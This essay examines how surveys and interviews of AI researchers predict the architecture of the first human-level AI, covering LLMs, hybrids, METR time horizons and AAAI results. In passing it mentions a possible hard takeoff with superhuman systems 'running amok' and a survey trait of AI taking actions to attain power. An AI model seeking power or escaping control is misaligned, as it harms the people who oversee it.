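|---|---|---|
| What is your modal guess? | An LLM with tweaks | LLMs will get there |
| Which approaches might contribute most? (Tick any number) | LLMs, new neural architectures and perhaps hybrids | Several routes are open |
| How likely is it to be an LLM with tweaks? | "Unlikely", meaning 40% | LLMs won't get there |
| Do you agree that it will be purely neural? | "Agree", meaning 75% | Deep learning is enough |

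So if most people in one survey guess an LLM, and most people in another call an LLM unlikely, the two groups might hold much the same opinion. Finding out would require asking both groups for probabilities.

Asking about each feature separately would help with overlapping categories, but the most likely answers for each feature may not combine into the most likely system. A respondent might give 40% to a single transformer, 30% to a single network of a new type, and 30% to several new networks working together. The single transformer is the most likely system. Asked about one feature at a time, this respondent would choose a new type of network (60%) and a single network (70%). An analyst combining these answers would report a single network of a new type, to which the respondent gives only 30%.

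Modal guesses are also hard to mark once the answer is known. If the first HLAI turns out to have a new neural architecture, the respondent who gave the LLM 40% will have made the same wrong guess as someone who was certain of an LLM. The Brier score, a standard way of marking forecasts, does separate them. It adds up the squared differences between each probability and the result, which counts as 1 for the form that arrived and 0 for the rest, so a lower score is better. The 40% respondent scores:

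0.40² + (0.35 − 1)² + 0.15² + 0.10² = 0.615

The person who was certain scores 1² + 1² = 2, the worst score possible.

### Spelling out the alternatives

Collecting a probability for every form would solve several of these problems, but the probabilities depend on how the survey describes the forms. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Breaking a description into its parts generally makes the event seem more likely. For example, people tend to give "death in an accident" a lower probability than a list of traffic accidents, drownings, electrocutions and all other accidents, even though both cover the same deaths.

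The theory assigns each description A an amount of support, s(A), which is roughly how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A as opposed to B is then:

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Replacing a vague description with a list of its parts can raise its support but not lower it. Suppose "an LLM with tweaks" and "something else" each have a support of 4, so the LLM gets a probability of 50%. The survey then replaces "something else" with a new neural architecture, a hybrid and a brain emulation, which have supports of 3, 2 and 1. The LLM's probability falls to 4/(4 + 6), or 40%, without any new evidence about AI.

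Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the idea on 59 junior doctors at Stanford. The doctors read about a 22-year-old woman with 12 hours of pain in her lower right abdomen. Half of them, chosen at random, gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half's list also included appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. All the doctors knew that the patient had only one condition and that the probabilities should add up to 100%.

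Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. Doctors with the long list, which named most of those other possibilities separately, gave them a total of 69%. The average for gastroenteritis was 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one. The doctors with the short list knew about appendicitis, and pain in this location is a textbook sign of it, but they still seem to have given it too little weight when the list didn't mention it.

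One objection is that people take a question as a hint. If a survey asks about brain emulation, they may infer that someone thinks it's a serious possibility. Redelmeier and colleagues accept that this may contribute, but doubt that it explains everything. In another of their experiments, 52 physicians in Tel Aviv each judged the probability of one of four possible outcomes for the same heart attack patient, knowing that colleagues were judging the others. Only one outcome could happen, but the average probabilities were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. When there were only two outcomes, survival or death in hospital, the averages from two groups of medical students added up to 99%. People therefore underrate alternatives that a question leaves vague, rather than simply overrating whatever it mentions.

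The effect may well be stronger for the first HLAI than for a stomach ache. *Support Theory* reports that it is stronger when people judge the probability of a single case than when they judge how often something happens, and the arrival of the first HLAI is a single case. But people who discuss the question for a living may already have thought through the alternatives.

A short menu with "an LLM" and "something else" will therefore tend to favour the LLM, while one that names five new paradigms will tend to favour novelty. McLean's open question may have worked somewhat like the short menu, because his interviewees knew a lot about LLMs and no one can describe in detail a paradigm that doesn't exist yet. Müller and Bostrom's menu could have had the opposite effect, since it has four options about minds and brains (cognitive science, cognitive architectures, computational neuroscience and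 whole brain emulation) and only one for artificial neural networks. Their respondents ticked boxes and did not give probabilities, so the medical results apply only loosely.

Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail. This is sensible, but hard to do when one option is a method nobody has thought of. More detail doesn't guarantee more accuracy either. In the heart attack experiment, every group gave its outcome a higher probability than the frequencies in the medical literature justify.

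### Why ask for the mode anyway

A modal guess gives a safety researcher something concrete to work on. Given a description of one system, the researcher can ask how it might fail and whether anyone could follow its reasoning, whereas probabilities spread over four vague categories don't suggest any particular experiment. Eli Lifland makes a similar case for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress that he, Daniel Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that working through a specific hypothesis in detail is still valuable, even an unlikely one.

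Asking for the mode also suits an interview. Most experts can describe the system they think most likely in a minute or two and then take questions about it. To get a full distribution, the interviewer and the expert would first have to agree on categories that don't overlap, which raises the same problems as a menu. The numbers might not be very informative either, since few people have a real reason to say 35% rather than 30%. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point to McLean about dates, saying that he could try to give numbers but they wouldn't add much to what he had already put into words.

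The main danger is that readers will take "most likely" to mean "probable", or will confuse the mode with the median, as happened with *AI 2027*. The scenario puts the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, in 2027. This was Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, but Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a blog post by a co-author, says that his median had moved to 2028 by the time of publication. The team kept 2027 because it was still his modal year and changing it would have been annoying. In forecasts like this, the mode is normally earlier than the median, because the event can't happen in the past but could be delayed by decades. Those late possibilities make the median later without changing the most likely year.

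Some newspapers later compared the 2027 date with new median forecasts, which made the authors' change of mind look bigger than it was. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* calls the comparison wrong, but admits that the team had not reported its old medians very prominently. Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2031 in April 2025 to January 2035 in January 2026, a change of about three and a half years that looks like seven or eight if measured from the scenario's 2027 date.

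An interviewer can prevent most of this confusion by asking for the modal guess and then how likely it is to be right. The respondent with the four options would say "an LLM with tweaks, 40%", which is hard to mistake for a prediction that LLMs will probably reach human level.

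## What AI safety researchers expect the first system to look like

Seven of the 17 safety experts McLean interviewed expected the first HLAI to be roughly a scaled-up LLM with tweaks. Four leaned towards something quite different from the best systems of the time, and the other six are in neither count. McLean didn't raise every topic with everyone, so the six may have had no opinion, talked about something else, or given an answer that fitted neither group. Depending on how many of those six would have chosen the LLM, its share could be anywhere from 41% to 76%. The LLM was the more common of the two answers McLean counted, but it's unclear whether most of the 17 expected it.

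McLean's chart of how many transformer-sized breakthroughs interviewees expected is even weaker evidence. He hadn't asked all of them for a number, so he estimated the rest from "the vibe of the conversation". Someone who sounded enthusiastic about LLMs could therefore appear on the chart with a low number they never gave. The chart also can't confirm the seven-to-four split, because both come from McLean's reading of the same conversations.

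The seven expected more than a bigger GPT-4. They thought developers would at least have to adjust the architecture and training, improve reinforcement learning, and add scaffolding so that the system could make and carry out plans. These changes could be large, and some of the four might have accepted "an LLM with tweaks" if "tweaks" could include changes that large.

Two of the seven would concentrate on LLMs regardless of the odds, because researchers can study LLMs now. That is a view about what to work on rather than a forecast. If those two interviewees were counted only for this reason, leaving them out would make the split on what will happen five to four.

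In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind says it focuses on the current paradigm partly because it considers this the most plausible route to highly capable systems in the foreseeable future, and partly "as a matter of pragmatism". It wants safety measures that a developer could put in place at any point, which is a reason to work on the systems that might become dangerous first. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) gives a similar explanation for the field's concentration on LLMs. Because they are the most generally capable models, they seem the best ones for learning about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The amount of safety research on LLMs is therefore a poor guide to how many researchers expect the first HLAI to be an LLM.

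### The seven's recipe and the systems of 2026

Developers have since added everything the seven listed. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and OpenAI used reinforcement learning to improve that reasoning. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* suggests "GPT-4-RL-CoT" as a more descriptive name, meaning GPT-4 with reinforcement learning and a chain of thought. Scaffolding has also improved greatly since AutoGPT. *Misalignment or misuse?* describes current AI agents as systems that an LLM directs, and calls it plausible that something like an LLM will direct future robots too.

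In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, thinks that much of the progress in early 2026 probably came from symbolic tools such as code interpreters and verifiers, and from the software around the model, rather than from scaling the model itself. He sees this as a vindication of hybrid systems. The seven could reply that they had predicted scaffolding from the start. Both descriptions fit the same systems, so the disagreement is mainly about whether a code interpreter counts as a tweak to the LLM or as a second component.

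The seven were right about at least the next few steps, but LLMs with these additions could still stall before they reach HLAI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) covers the best outside look at one laboratory so far. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to internal data and staff. Employees told METR that research there advances mainly with AI assistance rather than through fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

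### Running out of data

Adam Gleave, who heads the research organisation FAR.AI, argued that developers can't keep scaling LLMs indefinitely because they will eventually run out of training data. There may be enough data to reach HLAI first, but if there isn't, he thought developers would need a different kind of system that learns more efficiently.

The first part of this argument is hard to dispute, since people have written a limited amount of text. The second part assumes that LLMs can't get useful training from anywhere else. But models can write training text for other models, and developers vary greatly in how much they rely on this. According to *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024*, synthetic text made up 0.1% of the pretraining data for Meta's LLaMA 3.1, but supposedly 20% for Tencent's Hunyuan-Large. Reinforcement learning also produces new training material, because the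 model learns from its own attempts at a problem.

This works best when a program can check the answer, as in coding and much of mathematics, but no program can check whether a manager handled a quarrel between two employees well. A shortage of data could therefore keep LLMs worse than people at management long after they have surpassed people at programming. McLean's definition of HLAI covers both management and programming.

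METR found no evidence of a major obstacle in data, compute or algorithms that would stop Anthropic's progress in the next 12 months. But it isn't confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of the obstacles changed several times during the investigation. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. Gleave's shortage may still come, but so far developers seem to have found ways around it without giving up the transformer.

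### From short tasks to long ones

Gleave also doubted whether training on short tasks prepares a model for long ones. Developers trained the LLMs of 2023 on tasks such as textbook maths problems. Writing the textbook is a very different task, in which the author has to decide what to include and notice mistakes in earlier chapters while writing later ones. Gleave thought LLMs might eventually reach human level at any task if skill at solving the problems can be built up into skill at writing the book.

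METR's best-known test measures something close to this. METR estimates how long a set of software tasks takes human programmers and records how often each AI model succeeds at them. It then fits a curve relating success to task length. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. The journalist Timothy B. Lee lists the results up to Claude Opus 4.6 in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The newsletter article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* gives the figure METR published in May 2026 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

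| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | About 16 hours |

METR's time horizon has grown about 240-fold since GPT-4, the model that McLean's interviewees mostly had in mind. The latest figures are very uncertain because the best models now solve some of the hardest tasks in the test. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and METR says its June 2026 figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are not robust.

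Models might fail at long tasks simply because mistakes pile up. Suppose a model makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate, and let H be its 50% time horizon. Its chance of finishing a task of length t is then:

P(t) = 2^(−t/H)

On this assumption, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about 0.32H long. The results for Claude Opus 4.5 don't fit. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, which implies a 50% horizon of about 84 minutes. METR measured 4 hours and 49 minutes, more than three times as long. So the model fails some short tasks but does much better on long ones than its record on short ones would suggest. This is mild evidence that skill carries over, although the test included few long tasks.

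Real work is messier than METR's tasks. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's list of the differences. A program can score every METR task, none involves working with or against other agents, and few involve a scarce resource or carry heavy penalties for mistakes. Marcus adds that succeeding half the time is a low bar for an employee. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He finds that the tasks AI can handle there are much shorter than those on the chart, and that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts.

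In software, LLMs have gone from minutes-long tasks to hours-long ones without a new paradigm. This doesn't fully answer Gleave's doubt, because developers may have trained them on longer tasks, and writing a textbook is more like the messy work Naam describes than like METR's tests. But Gleave had much more reason for doubt in 2023, when four-minute tasks were the longest anyone had measured LLMs completing.

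### AlphaGo and the infinite graduates

Daniel Filan pointed out that when people were excited about AlphaGo, many expected the first generally intelligent system to look like it. Now that LLMs are in fashion, people expect LLMs to reach general intelligence, and they may be making the same mistake. He was inclined to think that AGI would be related to LLMs roughly as LLMs are related to AlphaGo.

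The comparison has become less unfavorable to LLMs since he made it. Like AlphaGo, LLMs already had a final stage of reinforcement learning, and in reasoning models this stage is a much larger part of training. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* describes "the revenge of RL safety", as older safety theory about reinforcement learning becomes relevant again. The people who expected another AlphaGo were partly right about the training, though it started from text rather than a game.

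Filan's prediction is also hard to test. AlphaGo and LLMs have a fair amount in common, and almost any future system will have something in common with LLMs. Unless he specifies which similarities count, an LLM with a new kind of memory and a completely new design could both confirm his prediction.

Filan also imagined Google having human-level LLMs, which would be a bit like being able to hire an infinite number of graduates. He thought this still wouldn't be enough to automate Google, because the company would quickly run out of people to supervise the graduates, and because LLMs can't build phones or maintain servers.

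The point about phones and servers is true, but McLean's definition leaves out physical work. The point about supervisors assumes that the graduates never learn to supervise each other, but real graduates do, usually within a few years. Supervising is also a cognitive task that companies pay for, so an LLM that couldn't do it wouldn't meet McLean's definition. The thought experiment shows that a company could have many capable assistants and still depend on people, but not that LLMs will never be more than assistants.

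The nearest thing to a real test is Anthropic in 2026. In informal Slack polls, employees guessed that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considers these guesses very weak evidence, and estimates that the company as a whole was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace. The numbers are too rough to take literally, but a 12-fold gain for individuals could shrink to a doubling for the company if AI sped up only about 55% of the work and the rest went at the old speed. Filan would presumably expect supervision to be a large part of the rest.

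### Reasoning without words

Ryan Greenblatt thought that a general and transformative model might have to reason in something other than language. People reason with words, but also with intuitions, emotions and mental pictures, while LLMs do most of their step-by-step reasoning in words. Greenblatt expected future models to need a deeper recurrent architecture, one that feeds its internal results back into itself, so that they could store and manipulate abstract ideas without putting them into language.

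A transformer processes each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of reasoning steps in a row before it outputs a token. To continue, it adds that token to its input and starts again from the first layer. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, each one can carry at most log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits of information. Inside the network, the same thought might be a list of 4,000 numbers at 16 bits each, or 64,000 bits. Less information is lost than the difference between these figures, because later steps can use some of the earlier internal results. But the model can't continue reasoning directly from its last layer's output.

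Written reasoning has turned out to be more powerful than Greenblatt's argument might suggest. Reasoning models since o1 have become better at hard problems largely by writing more before they answer. This was probably easiest in mathematics and programming, where people also do much of their thinking on paper. The argument may hold better for work such as product design, where experts can often see that something is wrong long before they can explain it.

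If Greenblatt is right, a small change in architecture could have large consequences for safety. A transformer with a recurrent loop might still count as an LLM with tweaks, but researchers could no longer check its reasoning by reading it.

### Many networks and automated tuning

David Krueger imagined the first HLAI as many networks working together. He speculated that transformer-like models might be its largest single part, or its building blocks, but that many other components remained to be invented. Researchers have tried multi-network designs and often abandoned them because someone had to spend weeks tuning each system and thinking about its particular problems. Krueger thought that AI could take over this work, and that designs "a little bit too complicated" for regular use would then become practical.

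For this to happen, the complicated designs have to be better in the first place, because automation makes simple designs cheaper to tune as well. Suppose a simple design is worth 10 units and costs 1 to tune, and a complicated one is worth 12 and costs 5. After tuning, the simple design is ahead by 9 to 7. If AI cuts the cost of tuning to a fifth, the complicated one is ahead by 11 to 9.8. More generally, with values v and tuning costs c, the complicated design comes out ahead once AI divides the cost of tuning by more than:

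k = (c_complicated − c_simple) / (v_complicated − v_simple)

In the example, k is 2. If the two designs were equally good, no amount of automation would favour the complicated one.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports that AI agents now speed up or partly automate jobs such as machine-learning engineering, algorithm discovery and the design of agent pipelines, but that it remains unclear how well self-improving systems can make frontier AI research itself more efficient.

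METR tested something very similar to Krueger's tuning, as reported in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Volunteers in a public project called the NanoGPT speedrun compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR gave six AI models an already highly tuned version and up to $10,000 each in running costs. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1% and 1.5% faster. People had needed roughly $2,500 of work for each 1%. The agents were better value than people up to a certain budget and worse value beyond it. That budget was between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model. The project's maintainer thought about 70% of the AI-generated ideas were usable in principle, but that many weren't very original.

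This is a modest result, and the volunteers had already made the easy improvements. It suggests that in mid-2026 AI could do some of the fiddly work Krueger had in mind, but not yet enough to make a difficult architecture practical.

Krueger's prediction depends on how fast this changes, because a fast transition might replace the architecture that people were using beforehand. Four of McLean's interviewees thought a hard takeoff likely, in which AI that can do AI research makes progress extremely fast, and one thought it unlikely. Krueger found it highly plausible that the world could go from roughly normal to superhuman AI systems running amok in less than a month. Ajeya Cotra expected the transition to take several months to a couple of years.

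METR estimates that Anthropic's progress had doubled in pace, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with a lot of uncertainty. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already passed the point that its own safety policy calls "dramatic acceleration". The speed of research doesn't show what it will produce, but this acceleration makes it less safe to assume that the first HLAI will use an architecture people chose by hand.

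### Will it at least be a neural network?

Four interviewees discussed whether HLAI might need something beyond deep learning, and three of them thought HLAI would most likely be made of some kind of neural network. Nora Belrose argued that deep learning works partly because it has captured some of the main principles of how the brain works. Adrià Garriga-Alonso pointed out that deep learning had delivered all the breakthroughs since 2010, and saw no reason for that to change before HLAI.

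Krueger was less sure, and gave a 60–80% chance that people will build HLAI primarily from deep learning. Even if he is the one of the four not counted among the three, he still considers deep learning the most likely basis, so all four may have given the same answer to McLean's actual question. He stressed that deep learning could be the most important part of the system and still not be "even close to the whole story".

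These answers are compatible with a mostly neural hybrid, such as an LLM with a proof checker. Garriga-Alonso's argument about who makes the breakthroughs would be weaker if Marcus is right that symbolic tools deserve much of the credit for recent ones. It isn't obvious that he is, because code interpreters existed for decades before neural networks could make good use of them.

### An uneven set of skills

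Several interviewees expected the first human-level system to be much better than people at some things and worse at others. McLean gave the example of AlphaZero, which is far better than any human at Go but useless for anything that isn't a well-defined game with a winner and a loser. Filan expected AI to become very superhuman at most relevant tasks while struggling with some edge cases for a long time.

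Greenblatt thought it plausible (around 40%) that the first systems to automate most human labour would seem much stupider than humans in some ways and much smarter in others. They might do the same work in quite different ways. For instance, a model with poor judgement could test a thousand solutions, while an engineer would think of three and pick one.

Richard Ngo thought the unevenness would depend largely on the length of a task, with longer tasks being harder for AI. The LLMs of the time could solve a five-minute maths puzzle but were nowhere near able to write a maths textbook. If this continued, AI would be extraordinarily good at short tasks by the time it could do tasks as long as people can. He predicted that the first HLAI would already have published "a bunch of theoretical physics papers" by the time developers got it to run autonomously for a month.

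By October 2026, papers attributed to AI had appeared, though in mathematics and not physics. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presents 722 manuscripts that OpenAI says an unreleased model wrote. Many include proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a program check every step, but OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors. Mathematicians will need time to judge how much the manuscripts matter. METR's longest measured time horizon, which estimates the length of tasks a model can complete by how long they take people, is about 16 hours, or a tenth of a working month.

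Anthropic claims a longer time horizon for the same model, Claude Mythos Preview. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites the company's documentation that the model beat human researchers at a time horizon of 40 hours. It also cites Anthropic's finding that the model made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the Claude models released in 2025. Even 40 hours is only a working week, so events have so far followed the order that Ngo predicted.

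Ngo's explanation seems weaker than his prediction. A mathematician might spend a month on one of these results, so a model that produces it has already done a month-long task by Ngo's measure. If a model can do a month of mathematics but not a month of office work, something besides length makes the office work hard. One likely reason is that office work is harder to check. A proof checker will accept or reject a proof in minutes, but it may take a year to find out whether a product plan was any good. If so, the first HLAI could be superhuman at proofs and code but barely adequate at jobs where feedback is slow.

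Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, suggested to McLean that the nature of the first HLAI isn't very important strategically.

### Later surveys of safety researchers

No later survey of safety researchers seems to have repeated McLean's question. The closest study is *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), for which Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 AI researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. The sample was not limited to safety specialists.

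The interviewers asked whether there is a clear, continuous path to AI that automates AI research. Researchers at frontier companies mostly thought so, and expected gradual improvements to be enough. Academics were more divided, and several saw major obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs. This disagreement resembles the one between McLean's groups of seven and four, but concerns an earlier milestone.

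The reasons people gave also resemble those in McLean's interviews. Data came up as a possible limit in five interviews and computing power in 11. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, because AI could search through the many settings that affect a model. This is close to Krueger's automated tuning. A PhD student doubted that current language models could come up with paradigm-shifting ideas. In 15 interviews, people separated having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder for AI. Field and colleagues also cite two smaller sets of interviews on automating AI research, with eight and five researchers.

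Published results from other surveys of the field cover dates and priorities but not form. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports responses from about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all recruited through a post on the forum LessWrong. Respondents rated statements on a five-point scale and predicted how the community as a whole would rate them. Most didn't expect AGI within five years, but they wrongly predicted that their colleagues did. If researchers misjudge when their colleagues expect AGI, they may also misjudge how many of them expect the first human-level AI to be an LLM.

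CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* surveyed a panel of 14 researchers on 14 statements and the readers of an online forum on 15 statements. The forum readers cast 1,444 votes. CaML works to build compassion for all sentient beings into AI, and its statements were mainly about suffering, deception and the state of safety research.

*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* polled 59 people in February 2026 who were due to attend a summit on existential risk. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. The survey defined AGI as a system "(or collection of systems)" that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. A single LLM and Krueger's many networks could both meet this definition, so the dates don't show which one respondents expected. Several respondents said they gave later dates because the definition included physical jobs, and one expected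 robots to be the limiting factor.

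## What the wider AI research community expects

Most AI researchers don't specialise in safety, and pollsters have asked them about the form of human-level AI for about as long as they have asked about its date. According to Müller and Bostrom, Donald Michie's 1972 poll included a question on "contributions from brain studies to machine intelligence". In 2006, Dartmouth College hosted AI@50, a conference marking fifty years since the workshop that gave AI its name. Participants voted on when people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate human thought on a machine. Of the 89 who voted, 6% thought people already understood enough, and 21% thought they never would. Participants also voted on when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence, with no mention of the brain, and 41% of 123 voters chose "never". The second goal is broader, which may explain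 the difference, but mentioning the brain as a route may also have made the first goal easier to imagine.

In 2009 Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel gave a paper questionnaire to 21 participants in a conference on AGI. According to Müller and Bostrom, these participants saw a 50% chance that AI would pass a school exam for nine-year-olds by 2030, pass the Turing test (in which a machine has to convince people in conversation that it is human) by 2040, and do research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045. People could expect that order from almost any kind of system, so the dates are little evidence of what form the participants expected AI to take.

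### The menu of 2012 and 2013

No option on Müller and Bostrom's menu of 17 approaches reached 50%, although respondents could tick as many as they liked.

| Most chosen | Share | Least chosen | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% | Bayesian nets | 2.6% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% | Robotics | 4.1% |
| Algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience | 42.0% | Swarm intelligence | 13.6% |
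| Artificial neural networks | 39.6% | No method will ever contribute | 17.8% |
| Faster computing hardware | 37.3% | Algorithmic complexity theory | 20.7% |
| Large-scale datasets | 35.5% | Logic-based systems | 21.3% |

The top three approaches all involve learning from human minds or brains. A cognitive architecture, for example, is a program that combines modules for memory, perception and planning according to some theory of how the mind works. Neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets come next, and together they roughly describe how developers went on to build LLMs. But about 60% of respondents didn't tick neural networks, even though they could tick several options and deep learning was starting to dominate the field.

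Another 32.5% selected methods "currently completely unknown". The transformer, introduced in 2017, was unknown at the time of the survey and is also a neural network, so those who chose unknown methods and those who chose neural networks can both cite it in support of their answer.

Some results depend on the names of the options. "Embodied systems" got 34.9% and "robotics" got 4.1%, although a robot is the standard example of an embodied system. Respondents may have taken the first to mean a theory of intelligence and the second a branch of engineering. About 30 people ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", but only seven chose "never" when asked next for the year with a 50% chance of success. So at least 23 of the 30 either skipped that question or contradicted themselves. Perhaps they meant that no single method would be enough.

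The four groups of respondents gave similar answers except on whole brain emulation. Of the participants in the AGI conferences, 46% ticked it, but none of the 29 most-cited authors who replied did. If each of those authors had had a 29% chance of ticking it, the share in the whole survey, the probability of no ticks would be about one in 20,000. The AGI participants supplied roughly two-thirds of the ticks for brain emulation, and without them its share would have been about 16%.

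Müller and Bostrom also found no relevant correlation between the approaches people favoured and the dates they gave. They had thought, for instance, that people who favoured embodied systems might give later dates. A survey of 170 people could easily miss a weak correlation, but they found no evidence that an expert's date predicts well what kind of system that expert has in mind.

### Traits of the systems of 2043

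In October 2023, AI Impacts asked how likely it was that at least some state-of-the-art systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. The traits concerned things like trustworthiness, predictability, capabilities and how far a system directs itself, and the question did not mention architectures. Between 649 and 667 people answered for each trait. Because 2043 is close to the survey's 2047 date for HLMI, the answers describe systems from about the time respondents thought human-level AI might arrive.

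*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the median answer was at least "even chance" (40–60%) for ten of the eleven traits. The exception was "take actions to attain power", which the paper calls arguably the most sinister trait. Answers varied widely, and no more than 55% of respondents chose "very likely" or "very unlikely" for any trait.

The median respondent gave an "even chance" that some AI systems in 2043 "can be trusted to accurately explain their actions". Respondents were more pessimistic about 2028. 61% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that users of typical leading systems would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choice, and only 20% thought it "likely" or "very likely". They may expect researchers to make progress on explanations in the 15 years between. But the 2043 question is also much easier to satisfy, because it is about some systems,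 while the 2028 question is about typical ones.

The 2028 answers are weak evidence about form. A purely symbolic program can in principle list the rules it applied, so people who expected such programs to lead the field by 2028 should have been more optimistic. The doubts are consistent with expecting the leading systems to still be mostly neural, but also with expecting hybrids with a large neural part. An even chance in 2043 is consistent with almost any architecture.

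### Who answered the AAAI survey

The AAAI survey of 2024–2025 comes closest to asking the wider community whether today's methods will be enough to produce AGI. The Decoder reports that 76% of respondents doubted that scaling up those methods would do so.

The survey had 475 participants, but they chose which themes to answer questions on. AAAI gives the share who answered on reasoning and on embodied AI, and *AI Perception vs. Reality* (Brooks, 2025), another chapter of the same report, gives the share for its own theme. For two more themes, the number of respondents can be worked out from the decimals in the published percentages. On AI agents, for example, 68.86% and 29.34% match 115 and 49 people out of 167.

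| Theme | Share of the 475 who answered | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 55% | 262 |
| AI perception and reality | 36% | 171 |
| AI agents (worked out) | 35% | 167 |
| Ethics and safety (worked out) | 34% | 160 |
| Embodied AI | 31% | 147 |

If the AGI theme was about as popular as these, between 147 and 262 people answered it, and the 76% represents between 112 and 199 of them.

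The more serious problem is that people who choose to answer questions about AGI may differ from those who skip them. Let r be the share of participants who answered a theme and q the share of those who agreed with a statement. The share of all participants who agree with it must then lie between:

r × q and r × q + (1 − r)

The lower limit assumes that everyone who skipped the theme disagrees, and the upper limit that they all agree. With q at 76%, the range is 42% to 87% if 55% answered, and 24% to 93% if only 31% did. The true figure is probably far from both limits, but even the direction of the bias is hard to guess, because the theme could have attracted both enthusiasts for AGI and people who are tired of hearing about it.

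### How much symbolic AI?

In the reasoning theme, 61.8% of respondents thought that human-level reasoning will require at least 50% symbolic techniques. That is about 162 people, or 34% of everyone who took the survey. The bias here probably favors symbolic techniques, because 79% of the people who chose this theme said that reasoning was relevant to their own research, and symbolic methods have been most successful in research on reasoning.

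The result also depends a lot on people who chose exactly half. Only 24.8% gave 75% or more, so if the options went up in steps of 25 points, 37% of respondents picked the middle of the scale, which people often choose when they have no firm opinion. Most of those who answered think at least half must be symbolic, but only a quarter think more than half must be.

Many of them probably understood "symbolic" loosely. When AAAI asked what a process needs to count as reasoning, 23.7% chose a formal system and solver and 37.4% chose guaranteed correctness, while 77.5% chose the ability to incorporate knowledge and 72.5% chose the ability to provide explanations. Someone who uses the term loosely might count a code interpreter or a searchable database as symbolic, and LLMs already use both.

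Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, a reprint of a *Nature* article from November 2025, says that the "vast majority" of AAAI members who answered did not think neural networks alone would be enough for human-level intelligence, but it gives no percentage. This is a weaker claim than the 61.8% figure, since even someone who thinks 5% of the system must be symbolic would agree that neural networks alone are not enough.

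The article gives a good example of what a symbolic part can add. Jiayuan Mao, an AI researcher who did her PhD at MIT, worked on systems that answer questions such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. By her account, a pure neural network needs 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy. Her system, which uses a neural network to recognise the objects and a symbolic program to work out the relations, needs a tenth as many. With a hundredth as many, it still gets 92%. Savings like this could help if LLMs run out of data, as Adam Gleave worries they will, but spatial relations between a few objects are unusually easy to write down as rules. Leslie Kaelbling, Mao's supervisor, thinks that trying to turn all of common sense into mathematics is "almost surely a bad idea".

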